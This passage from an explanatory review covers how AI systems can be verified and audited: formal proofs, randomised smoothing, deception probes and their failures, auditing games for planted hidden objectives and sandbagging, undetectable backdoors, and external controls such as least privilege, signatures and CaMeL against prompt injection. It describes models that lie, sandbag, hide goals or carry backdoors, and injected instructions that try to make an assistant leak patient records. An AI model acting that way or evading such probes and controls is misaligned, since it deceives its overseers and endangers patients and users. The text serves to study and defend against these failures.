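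The tables are also much simpler than real ones. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 54,000 for each of their current turning networks. They therefore do not present their file sizes as a forecast for a certified product.

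### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators have not settled on one kind of proof that makes a neural network acceptable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration have issued initial guidance, and EASA was still consulting on a new edition when Christensen and colleagues wrote their paper.

Under EASA's guidance, as Christensen and colleagues describe it, a developer should provide a measurable bound on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on its training data. The developer should also test the network against a formal list of requirements and show that it behaves stably throughout its intended conditions, including rare ones. EASA acknowledges in the guidance that the usual statistical bounds are too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets these objectives because no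 new inputs remain once a program has checked every entry, though this is their own reading of the guidance and not a ruling by EASA.

Developers have fitted machine learning into the existing certification process for less critical functions, up to level C, the third of five levels of criticality. One example is a network that recognises runway signs. Level A covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Christensen and colleagues cite research that found standard methods insufficient above level C, and a review that found no single method sufficient at every level.

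### Randomised smoothing

Solvers scale poorly to large image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) avoids analysing the network by defining a new classifier on top of it. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each, and gives the most common answer.

This "smoothed" classifier is provably stable. A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The share of copies that receive a given answer can therefore fall only by a limited amount. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of the copies receive the top answer, no change smaller than

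R = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

The formula for R is a theorem, but p is estimated by sampling. Suppose an eye clinic makes 1,000 noisy copies of a retina photograph with σ = 0.5, and the network reports disease in all of them. By the zero-failure formula, the clinic can claim with 95 percent confidence that p is at least 99.7 percent. This gives R = 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. If the network reported disease in all of 10,000 copies, R would rise only to about 1.72.

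This kind of certificate therefore combines a proof with a statistical guarantee. The program draws the noise itself, so the samples are independent and come from exactly the right distribution, two assumptions that are often doubtful in failure-rate tests. But an unlucky sample can still make a certificate wrong, with a probability of up to 1 in 20 at 95 percent confidence. A developer who certifies thousands of images would need a higher confidence level.

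The certified changes are also very small. The 2019 paper reports a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, that was provably right on 49 percent of images for any change of size up to about 0.5. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5 could alter one colour value by half its range. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image, it would alter each by a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which nobody could see.

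*Science of Safe AI* criticises the field for concentrating on small mathematical changes to an image, when rain, fog or a sticker on a road sign changes it far more. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) partly addresses this by training a second network to produce realistic changes from a short list of numbers, then adding the noise to those numbers instead of the pixels. The certificate then covers changes that are more natural, but only those the second network can produce.

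### What the hardness results rule out

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a simple property is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This is a strong reason to doubt that a cleverer solver could avoid the doubling of cases.

Their proof turns one of these puzzles into a network. The puzzle consists of a list of conditions such as "a or b or c", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

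1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when at least one letter is true and 0 when none is. A network can compute this for every condition and add up the results. The total reaches the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

This result concerns the worst case over all networks, and a particular network may be much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random puzzles of this type, with up to 100 letters each, and four tools solved all 100 networks.

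Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more absolute but applies to general computer programs, which can run for an unlimited time and use unlimited memory. It rules out any method that always correctly decides whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, suppose a perfect checker could decide whether a program ever prints a particular dangerous sentence. Someone could take any program that prints nothing and make it print that sentence when it finishes. The checker's answer would then show whether the original program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for all programs.

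Despite Rice's theorem, engineers can prove properties of a particular program, and they regularly do so for the kind of ordinary software that surrounds a model. The theorem also does not apply to a network with a fixed number of inputs, each stored with a fixed number of digits. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so someone could in principle try them all, although for a language model this would take far too long to be practical.

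### The trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, builds on these results to argue that no method can certify an AI system's good behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs. An ideal verifier would have three qualities:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a bad system.
- **Completeness:** it never rejects a good one.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows only moderately with the size of the system.

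Under Agarwal's theorem, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast, though it can be any two of these. Reluplex is sound and complete but can take exponentially long. Bound propagation without splitting is sound and fast but fails to certify some good networks. A program that approves everything is complete and fast but not sound.

One half of the argument relies on NP-completeness and, for general programs, on Rice's theorem. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not apply to language models with a fixed input length and finite precision, so only the NP-completeness result applies to them.

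The other half concerns limited evidence. Agarwal's example is a program that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The program counts as good if its threshold is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output except on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier cannot tell them apart unless it tries an input in that gap, and any finite set of queries leaves gaps.

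This argument is sound if a fast verifier can learn about the system only by running it on particular inputs, as in testing from outside. A verifier that can read the program can compare the threshold with 0.05 directly. The proof by hand also covered infinitely many values of x without running the network on any of them. The second half therefore limits an auditor who has only a chat window much more than one who has the weights. The trilemma still holds for an auditor with the weights, provided that NP-complete problems have no fast solution.

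In practice, completeness is the easiest of the three to give up. If a fast and sound verifier cannot prove or disprove a property, the developer can retrain the network, narrow the claim or allow more time. Some safe networks will still fail to get a certificate. None of these theorems rules out proving that a particular network keeps a narrow property over a bounded range of inputs, and the competition's winner produced almost 2,000 such proofs.

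### No formula for harmful advice

Unlike the collision properties, the property "the assistant gives no harmful medical advice" has no agreed formula. A verifier would need a rule that classifies every possible question-and-answer pair as harmful or harmless.

The safety of a sentence can depend on context, so a list of forbidden sentences would not be enough to define safety. "Take two more paracetamol tablets" is good advice for most adults with a headache but dangerous for someone who has already taken the daily maximum. If the patient has not mentioned the earlier tablets, nothing in the model's input distinguishes the two cases. An answer can also do harm by leaving out a warning, and doctors disagree about which warnings are necessary. The participants in *Science of Safe AI* agreed that safety depends on context, and listed languages for writing context-dependent safety requirements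 as an open research problem.

The competition includes an attempt to get closer. Its safeNLP benchmark contains two small networks that classify sentences, one trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and the other on medical queries. A developer could use such a network to screen messages before they reach a chatbot. The benchmark's designers prepared each check as follows:

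1. They took a sentence that the network should recognise, and generated variants with the same meaning by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing.
2. A separate language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box that contained all the variants, with one range for each of the 30 numbers.
4. The verifier had to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box.

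Two tools settled all 1,080 checks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but a patient may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. The proofs also do not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. Even a perfect result would show only that the filter recognises certain questions, not that the chatbot's answers are safe.

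A second network can also define the property. One benchmark in the competition uses a network that generates pictures of a car at a requested distance. No formula gives the apparent distance of a car in a picture, so a second network estimates it, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A hospital could similarly train a classifier to score answers for harm and try to prove that the assistant never produces an answer with a high score. If the classifier overlooked a dangerous drug interaction, the assistant could still give harmful advice even though the proof was valid.

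The remaining option is to prove a narrower property, such as "the drafted dose of paracetamol never exceeds four grams a day", which can be written as an exact formula. For a small network that calculates doses from a patient's age, weight and kidney function, a current solver could probably prove or disprove it in seconds. But a draft of four grams a day for a child who weighs 15 kilograms would satisfy that property. The hospital would have to add limits for each weight, for liver disease and for each combination of drugs, and a pharmacist would have to set each one.

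## Inspecting the inside of a model

Two models can answer every test prompt identically and still have different weights, so an auditor who can inspect the weights has information that a tester who sees only the answers lacks. It is harder to say whether that information can ever show that a model has no hidden aim and is not deceptive. An exact proof would settle the question, but nobody has a formal definition of deception or a hidden aim, so researchers look for signs of them in the model's internal activity.

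### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads them, and building one for deception takes four steps:

1. The researcher collects labelled examples by prompting the model to be honest in some cases and to deceive in others.
2. For each example, the researcher records the activations h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and so on at one layer.
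3. A standard fitting program finds a weight for each activation, so that the score w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … tends to be high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones.
4. The researcher sets an alarm threshold using ordinary answers, and then tests the probe on new cases.

The best-known deception probe comes from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes its design. The training examples were true and false statements, each following an instruction to be honest or to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill's team cut the last five words off each statement and trained the probe on the five tokens before the cut. In use, the probe scores every token of an answer and averages the scores. The threshold is meant to flag 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions.

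Seth and Sankarapu report an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999 for the probe. AUC here is the chance that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one. The probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores instead of each answer's average score. When they set the threshold as the study described, detection on one test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

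If 2 of the hospital's 2,000 daily drafts were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch one or two of them, but even with a 1 percent false-positive rate it would also raise about 20 false alarms.

### Lies of a different kind

Cooney and colleagues tested the same probe design on 31 open-weight models they had prompted to lie. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to work better on more capable models.

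They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or deliberate mistakes in maths. The probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52. Its AUC was 0.75, so its scores carried some information, but the threshold set on ordinary answers was wrong for these models. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", scored a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The best detector, at 0.82, was another language model that read the written reasoning, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

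Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied lies that cannot be distinguished from honest replies by their wording. Models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests had shown that they knew them. For one model, 78 lies and 112 honest replies were exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." One detector flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether or not it was true.

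The researchers then built a probe from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The probe separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. Across the wider benchmark, all six detectors they compared missed more than half of the lies on every model when allowed to flag 1 percent of each dataset's honest answers.

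A perfect score may also reflect a difference in the prompts. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on lies about history and then separated lies from honest answers about other subjects without a mistake. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game.

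### What a silent probe is worth

A probe that raises an alarm gives the auditor something to investigate. If it raises no alarm, that is evidence that nothing is wrong only to the extent that the probe would have raised one if something were. The likelihood ratio that Kaur applies to clean test prompts also works here. If a probe catches 73 percent of lies and flags 1 percent of honest answers, not flagging an answer multiplies the odds that it is a lie by 0.27. A probe with the same false-positive rate but a balanced accuracy of 0.52 catches about 5 percent of lies, so not flagging an answer multiplies the odds by 0.96, which is almost no evidence.

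The auditor cannot tell which figure applies to the supplier's model, because a probe finds only what resembles its training examples. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of activations that encode deception, removed each one they found, and searched again. They counted from 20 separate combinations in one model to nearly 100 in others, while a single linear probe reads only one.

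The labels may also be wrong. On the usual definition, a model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it says, but training it to say something false may instead change its belief or teach it to give the false answer automatically. Cooney and colleagues found that an earlier model, trained to treat its user as female and deny it, still assumed a male user 23 percent of the time. In another popular dataset, an automated check gave a different result from the answer key in 34 percent of the cases labelled as lies, so some of those answers may have been correct.

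For question C, a deception probe is the wrong instrument anyway. An assistant can give a visitor another patient's diagnosis quite openly.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers have no confirmed natural example of a highly capable model with a secret aim, so they train a model to have one and ask auditors to find the aim. In the best-known of these auditing games, held in 2025, four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models (the programs that score answers during training) and to conceal that it did so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team without access to the training data. This comparison does not isolate the value of inspecting the model's internals, because the training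 data may have revealed the aim.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that solved the same game in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when many agents pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to solving it. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be inflated.

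The results of a larger comparison were less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, in 56 models and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI agent with ordinary chat access included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58 percent without examining the model's internals. It gave the model many openings of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format.

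Tools that read or altered activations helped the auditing agent on the easiest group of models, where its success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but made little difference on models trained on sample conversations. One tool that pushed the activations towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3 percent. Some tools found the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it, so a better agent might get more out of them.

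Auditors can find problems without access to a model's internals when the model does not hide them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human with an automated tester correctly identified three planted saboteurs and two harmless models from about 2,100 transcripts per audit. The automated tester alone flagged only one saboteur. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested clinical models with planted biases and found that audits without internal access succeeded more often when the model stated its bias.

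The best argument for access to the weights comes from a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors had 160 working hours to judge five models and got one right. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but also responded to harmless quirks that the opposing team had planted, such as double negatives.

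The auditors then received permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved harmless models, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. But an auditor checking for a dangerous capability does not need to know whether the model was hiding it. Failure after such training is better evidence that a model lacks the capability than failure on any number of extra prompts. However, the planted sandbagging may have been unusually easy to undo, and the demonstration has to come from the same kind of task.

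### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model's results on the bank's accuracy tests would look normal, but the company could sell applicants a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

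They prove two results about what the bank could discover:

| | Testing from outside | Inspecting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers from certain training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems that computer scientists believe to be hard really are |
| What the auditor has | Unlimited questions to the original and the altered model, within a practical running time | The architecture, weights and training data |
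| Conclusion | No efficient method finds even one input on which the two differ | No efficient method can tell whether the model has a backdoor |

The second result rules out any general claim that full access to the weights is enough to prove a backdoor absent. The vendor can even follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that training starts from. The result does not show that someone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model.

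The theorem also limits mathematical verification. A sound verifier cannot certify a backdoored network as stable under small changes. If such a verifier were fast and certified the clean networks, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out for the training methods it covers.

A buyer could instead check the training. If the buyer supplies the random numbers and the vendor proves that it ran the agreed program, the vendor cannot tamper with the numbers or the program. Such proofs take much more computation than the training alone, and they do not help much if the buyer also relies on the vendor to design the program. Training the finished model a little further may not remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive it.

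An outsider who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if training can teach a model the hidden trigger rule from such examples, a defender can learn the rule the same way. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But an auditor who has never seen the trigger has no such examples, and the result does not cover a vendor who controls the weights or the random numbers.

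### Compact proofs

Understanding a model's mechanism can shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny models, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can try all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs.

The models find the largest number in a sequence by giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less, then copying whatever gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check the attention and the copying separately, instead of running the model on every sequence.

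| Proof | Calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the parts of the model separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must allow for the largest possible error in everything the explanation leaves out. These allowances build up from one part of the model to the next, even when the actual errors are small.

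Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method that uses a second network to break the activations at every layer into a shared list of features. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave informative bounds for individual layers but none for the whole model. The paper describes the method as not yet practical for large models.

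These proofs also support a claim about how often a model is correct. A proof of 95.3 percent accuracy allows the model to do anything on the other 4.7 percent of inputs. A proof that a model never does something would need a bound of 100 percent.

### What access auditors need and get

A probe requires reliable labelled examples and the model's activations on inputs that the auditor chooses. The test for sandbagging requires permission to train a copy of the model, and a compact proof requires the weights. The auditor may need control over the training run to check for a vendor's backdoor.

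Some developers have given outside evaluators partial access to their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before answering. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside testers secure access to early versions of GPT-5. Raw reasoning can reveal much that a final answer does not, but it is still text and cannot replace activations. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add internal evidence to such voluntary arrangements. They wrote in May 2026 that independent verifiers working under current rules lacked the access that the deception probe and the 2025 auditing game had required.

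A hospital has much less bargaining power than METR, but it can choose an assistant built on an open-weight model. Its auditor could then record activations and train copies without asking the developer. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer had not planted a backdoor, because a file of weights contains no proof of how the model was trained.

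## Limits built into the surrounding system

Suppose the supplier has planted a backdoor in the hospital's assistant, so that a certain phrase in a patient's notes makes it draft an order for a lethal dose. An auditor who inspects the weights may never find the backdoor. But the order can't take effect without a clinician's signature if the pharmacy's software rejects all unsigned orders, and the auditor can examine that software.

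The hospital then has to show only that the system blocks unsigned orders, which depends on an ordinary program. Suppose the program gives each order one of five states: drafted, waiting, signed, released or rejected. The auditor checks every step that changes an order's state and finds that only one leads to "released". That step starts from "signed", and the only step to "signed" requires a valid signature. An unsigned order therefore cannot reach "released", whatever text the model produces.

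The argument holds only if the model's output has no other way to reach the pharmacy and the model cannot change the program. An agent that can run code and has the administrator's password for the pharmacy's server would violate the second condition.

### From a missing tool to a second controller

The simplest limit is a missing connection. An assistant with no email tool and no network route to a mail server cannot send email, however cleverly someone prompts it. The auditor should test that the connection is really missing, since Anthropic's testers wrongly believed in 2026 that their test environments were offline. The limit also blocks legitimate email, so the hospital's assistant can't send a discharge summary to a family doctor that way.

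Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access that its current task requires. When a clinician opens the record of the patient in bed 12, the hospital's database could give the assistant temporary access to that record alone. If a hidden instruction makes the model request the record of the patient in bed 13, the database blocks the request. If the assistant used a general account, the same instruction could expose every record in the hospital. Least privilege largely answers question C for the assistant as installed, provided the software also clears the conversation before the next patient. It does not protect records that the model memorised in training.

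A digital signature ties a person's approval to one exact order. The clinician's smart card holds a secret number, the private key, and combines it with the text of the order to compute the signature. The pharmacy checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes 5 mg to 50 mg after signing, the check fails. The signed text also needs a serial number, or someone could submit yesterday's order again.

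Numerical limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent start payments. The OCC's framework treats this kind of authority as risky even in a simple agent. If the bank caps each payment at $10,000, the agent can still make 1,000 payments of $9,999 and move almost $10 million. The bank also needs a daily limit on the total amount, and a program outside the agent has to track that total.

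Some processes need constant adjustment, and nobody can sign each change. Engineers can then let a complex controller, such as a neural network, run the process while a much simpler one stands ready to take over. Consider a water tank 10 metres high. The level rises by at most half a metre a minute, the inlet valve takes two minutes to close, and a monitor reads the level once a minute. The monitor closes the valve if it reads 8.5 metres or more, and the network cannot override it. In the worst case:

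- The level is just under 8.5 metres at one reading, so the monitor does nothing.
- The level is just under 9 metres at the next reading, and the monitor starts to close the valve.
- The level rises by at most another metre in the two minutes before the valve has closed.

The tank therefore never overflows. The proof relies on assumptions about the flow, the valve and the sensor, but none about the network. If the sensor can read 0.3 metres too low, the engineers have to lower the threshold to 8.2 metres.

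The margin prevents the network from using the top 15 percent of the tank. *Science of Safe AI* warns that exaggerated worst-case assumptions can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe, which could happen here if the town needed the water for a fire. The simple controller also needs a safe state to move to. Closing the inlet is safe for the tank, but stopping an infusion that maintains a patient's blood pressure could kill the patient. A monitor can only act on something it can measure, such as a water level.

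### Every route to the pharmacy

Question B is whether an order can go out without a clinician's signature. Suppose the hospital decides that an order has gone out when it reaches the pharmacy's queue or an infusion pump. The auditor should work backwards from those two places, because the assistant's design documents would show only the routes its designers remembered. The queue's access settings list every account and program that can write to it, including some unrelated to the assistant.

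| Route | How an unsigned order could go out | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Signature screen | The pharmacy's software accepts a missing or invalid signature | Submit test orders with no signature, with one from someone who may not prescribe, and with a dose that changed after signing |
| Direct link to the queue | The assistant's server has an account that can write to the queue | List the accounts with write access and try to write from that server |
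| Direct link to a pump | The pump takes settings from any device on the ward's network | Send a test pump an unsigned setting |
| Emergency screen | Staff use it when the main system is down, and it skips the check | Submit an unsigned order there, and confirm that the assistant cannot reach the screen |
| Changes to signed orders | The assistant edits or renews an order and the old signature stays attached | Edit and renew a signed test order |
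| Clinician's own session | The assistant runs on the clinician's computer and can press "sign" | Confirm that signing needs a physical act, such as entering a PIN on the card reader |
| Failed signature service | The queue lets orders through when it cannot check them | Switch the service off in a test system |
| Supplier and test accounts | A remote engineer or a test system writes to the live queue | Review these accounts and try each one |
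| People | A nurse copies a dose from an unsigned draft into a pump, or a pharmacist accepts a printout | Watch staff at work, and look for doses with no matching signed order |

The auditor can settle the first eight rows with access lists and test orders, but not the last, because a nurse who can set a pump by hand can copy any number from a screen. The hospital could make pumps require the barcode of a signed order, but staff need to be able to override that when a patient's heart stops. A strict control also gives people a reason to work around it. If signing takes a minute, staff may routinely use the emergency screen on busy nights.

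The auditor could therefore conclude that no unsigned order can reach the queue or a pump electronically, as long as the settings remain as they were on a given date and the clinicians' keys stay secret. For orders carried across by hand, the hospital can give only a failure rate. It should repeat the electronic tests after every change to the ordering software, the pumps or the network.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

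Since 2011, US law has required limits of this kind from stockbrokers with direct access to an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Under the rule, a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate another order.

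FINRA, which oversees US brokers, explains on its *Market Access* page that these controls must work before the trade and, with limited exceptions, be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The rule's text, as reproduced by LegalFix, also requires the broker to restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved in advance, which is a form of least privilege.

Knight Capital, a large broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it lacked such controls. The faulty program was conventional software, with no AI in it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault through three steps:

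1. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its code still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A change in 2005 broke the part that told this function when a customer's order was complete, and nobody retested it.
2. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function.
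3. On 1 August, customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept sending small orders without stopping.

Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it did not own.

The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff saw them grow on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old function there too.

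Knight had working controls, but most came before the router and could not catch a fault inside it. Another control capped the price of each order, but it did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before orders reached the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For the same reason, the hospital should check signatures at the pharmacy, after every program that could alter an order.

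Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls the year before, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data in live trading. The firm fixed that problem but did not check which other systems might send wrong orders. Its chief executive then certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the SEC did not accept this as a statement that the controls complied. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC.

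An auditor also has to check whether a limit is low enough. A working limit of $10 billion would have stopped nothing that morning. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists problems at brokers, including unreasonable capital thresholds and reliance on outside vendors' controls that the brokers do not understand.

### Protection systems and the CISA guidance

Many chemical plants and pipelines have a control system that continuously adjusts pumps and valves, and a separate protection system that shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a limit. If the protection system has its own sensors, logic and valves, engineers can let a neural network run the control system without giving the network any way to switch off the protection.

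Suppose the protection system meets level 2 of IEC 61508, so that it fails at most once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the network drives the pressure too high once a year, accidents should occur no more than about once in 100 years. So engineers only have to show that the network errs no more than once a year, which takes three years of clean operation by the zero-failure formula. Without a protection system, they would have to show that the network errs no more than once a century, which takes 300 years. But if the network errs ten times a year, the expected time between accidents can fall to ten years with the same protection system.

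The calculation also assumes that the two systems fail independently. If they share a pressure sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the network may keep raising the pressure while the protection system registers nothing unusual.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

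Much of its advice concerns permissions. A plant should push data out to the AI system instead of giving that system standing access to the control network. The agencies recommend a one-way transfer when the data goes to a business network. Their example is a program that has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to service equipment. They also want operators to limit how much AI can control equipment without a person in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant switches back to non-AI systems.

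An auditor can confirm that the maintenance program has no way to open a valve, but the program can still report that a failing generator is healthy. Engineers who trust that report may leave the generator running. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so manual control is a weak fallback unless operators have practised it.

Suppliers may also add routes that the plant's engineers do not know about. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise operators to ask for details in the contract, and for control over when AI features are on. An auditor who examined only the systems the plant bought as AI would miss these devices.

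### CaMeL

Language-model agents read text from strangers and then act, which exposes them to prompt injection attacks. For example, a referral letter might contain a hidden instruction for the hospital's assistant to send the patient's record to someone else. Developers can train a model to resist these attacks, but training does not guarantee that it will.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts what such text can cause. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a clinician asks the assistant to send a discharge summary to the family doctor named in the referral letter:

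1. A "privileged" model reads the clinician's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, finds the doctor's address and sends the summary.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the action.

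The hidden sentence cannot add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing it. But it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the policy has to catch that, perhaps by allowing summaries to go only to addresses in the hospital's directory. (The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Its "capabilities" are these labels on data, a usage from computer security, and have nothing to do with what a model can be brought to do.)

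A short program is also much easier to verify than a large network. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, translates the program into a finite set of states and checks it against rules before any tool runs. One of its rules is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source. The agent may therefore send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. If a program breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path, and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The checker simplifies loops, so it also rejects some safe programs.

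CaMeL makes agents less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 112 multi-step professional tasks that a lead agent shares out among specialised agents. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

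Other studies used AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. *AgentSys* (2026) gives these results for GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model:

| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 48.3% | 33.4% |
| Successful attacks | 30.7% | 0% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 tasks and let none of 629 attacks succeed. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences. On the more open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), agents with CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four models. No attack succeeded there either, but that would also be true of a system that did nothing.

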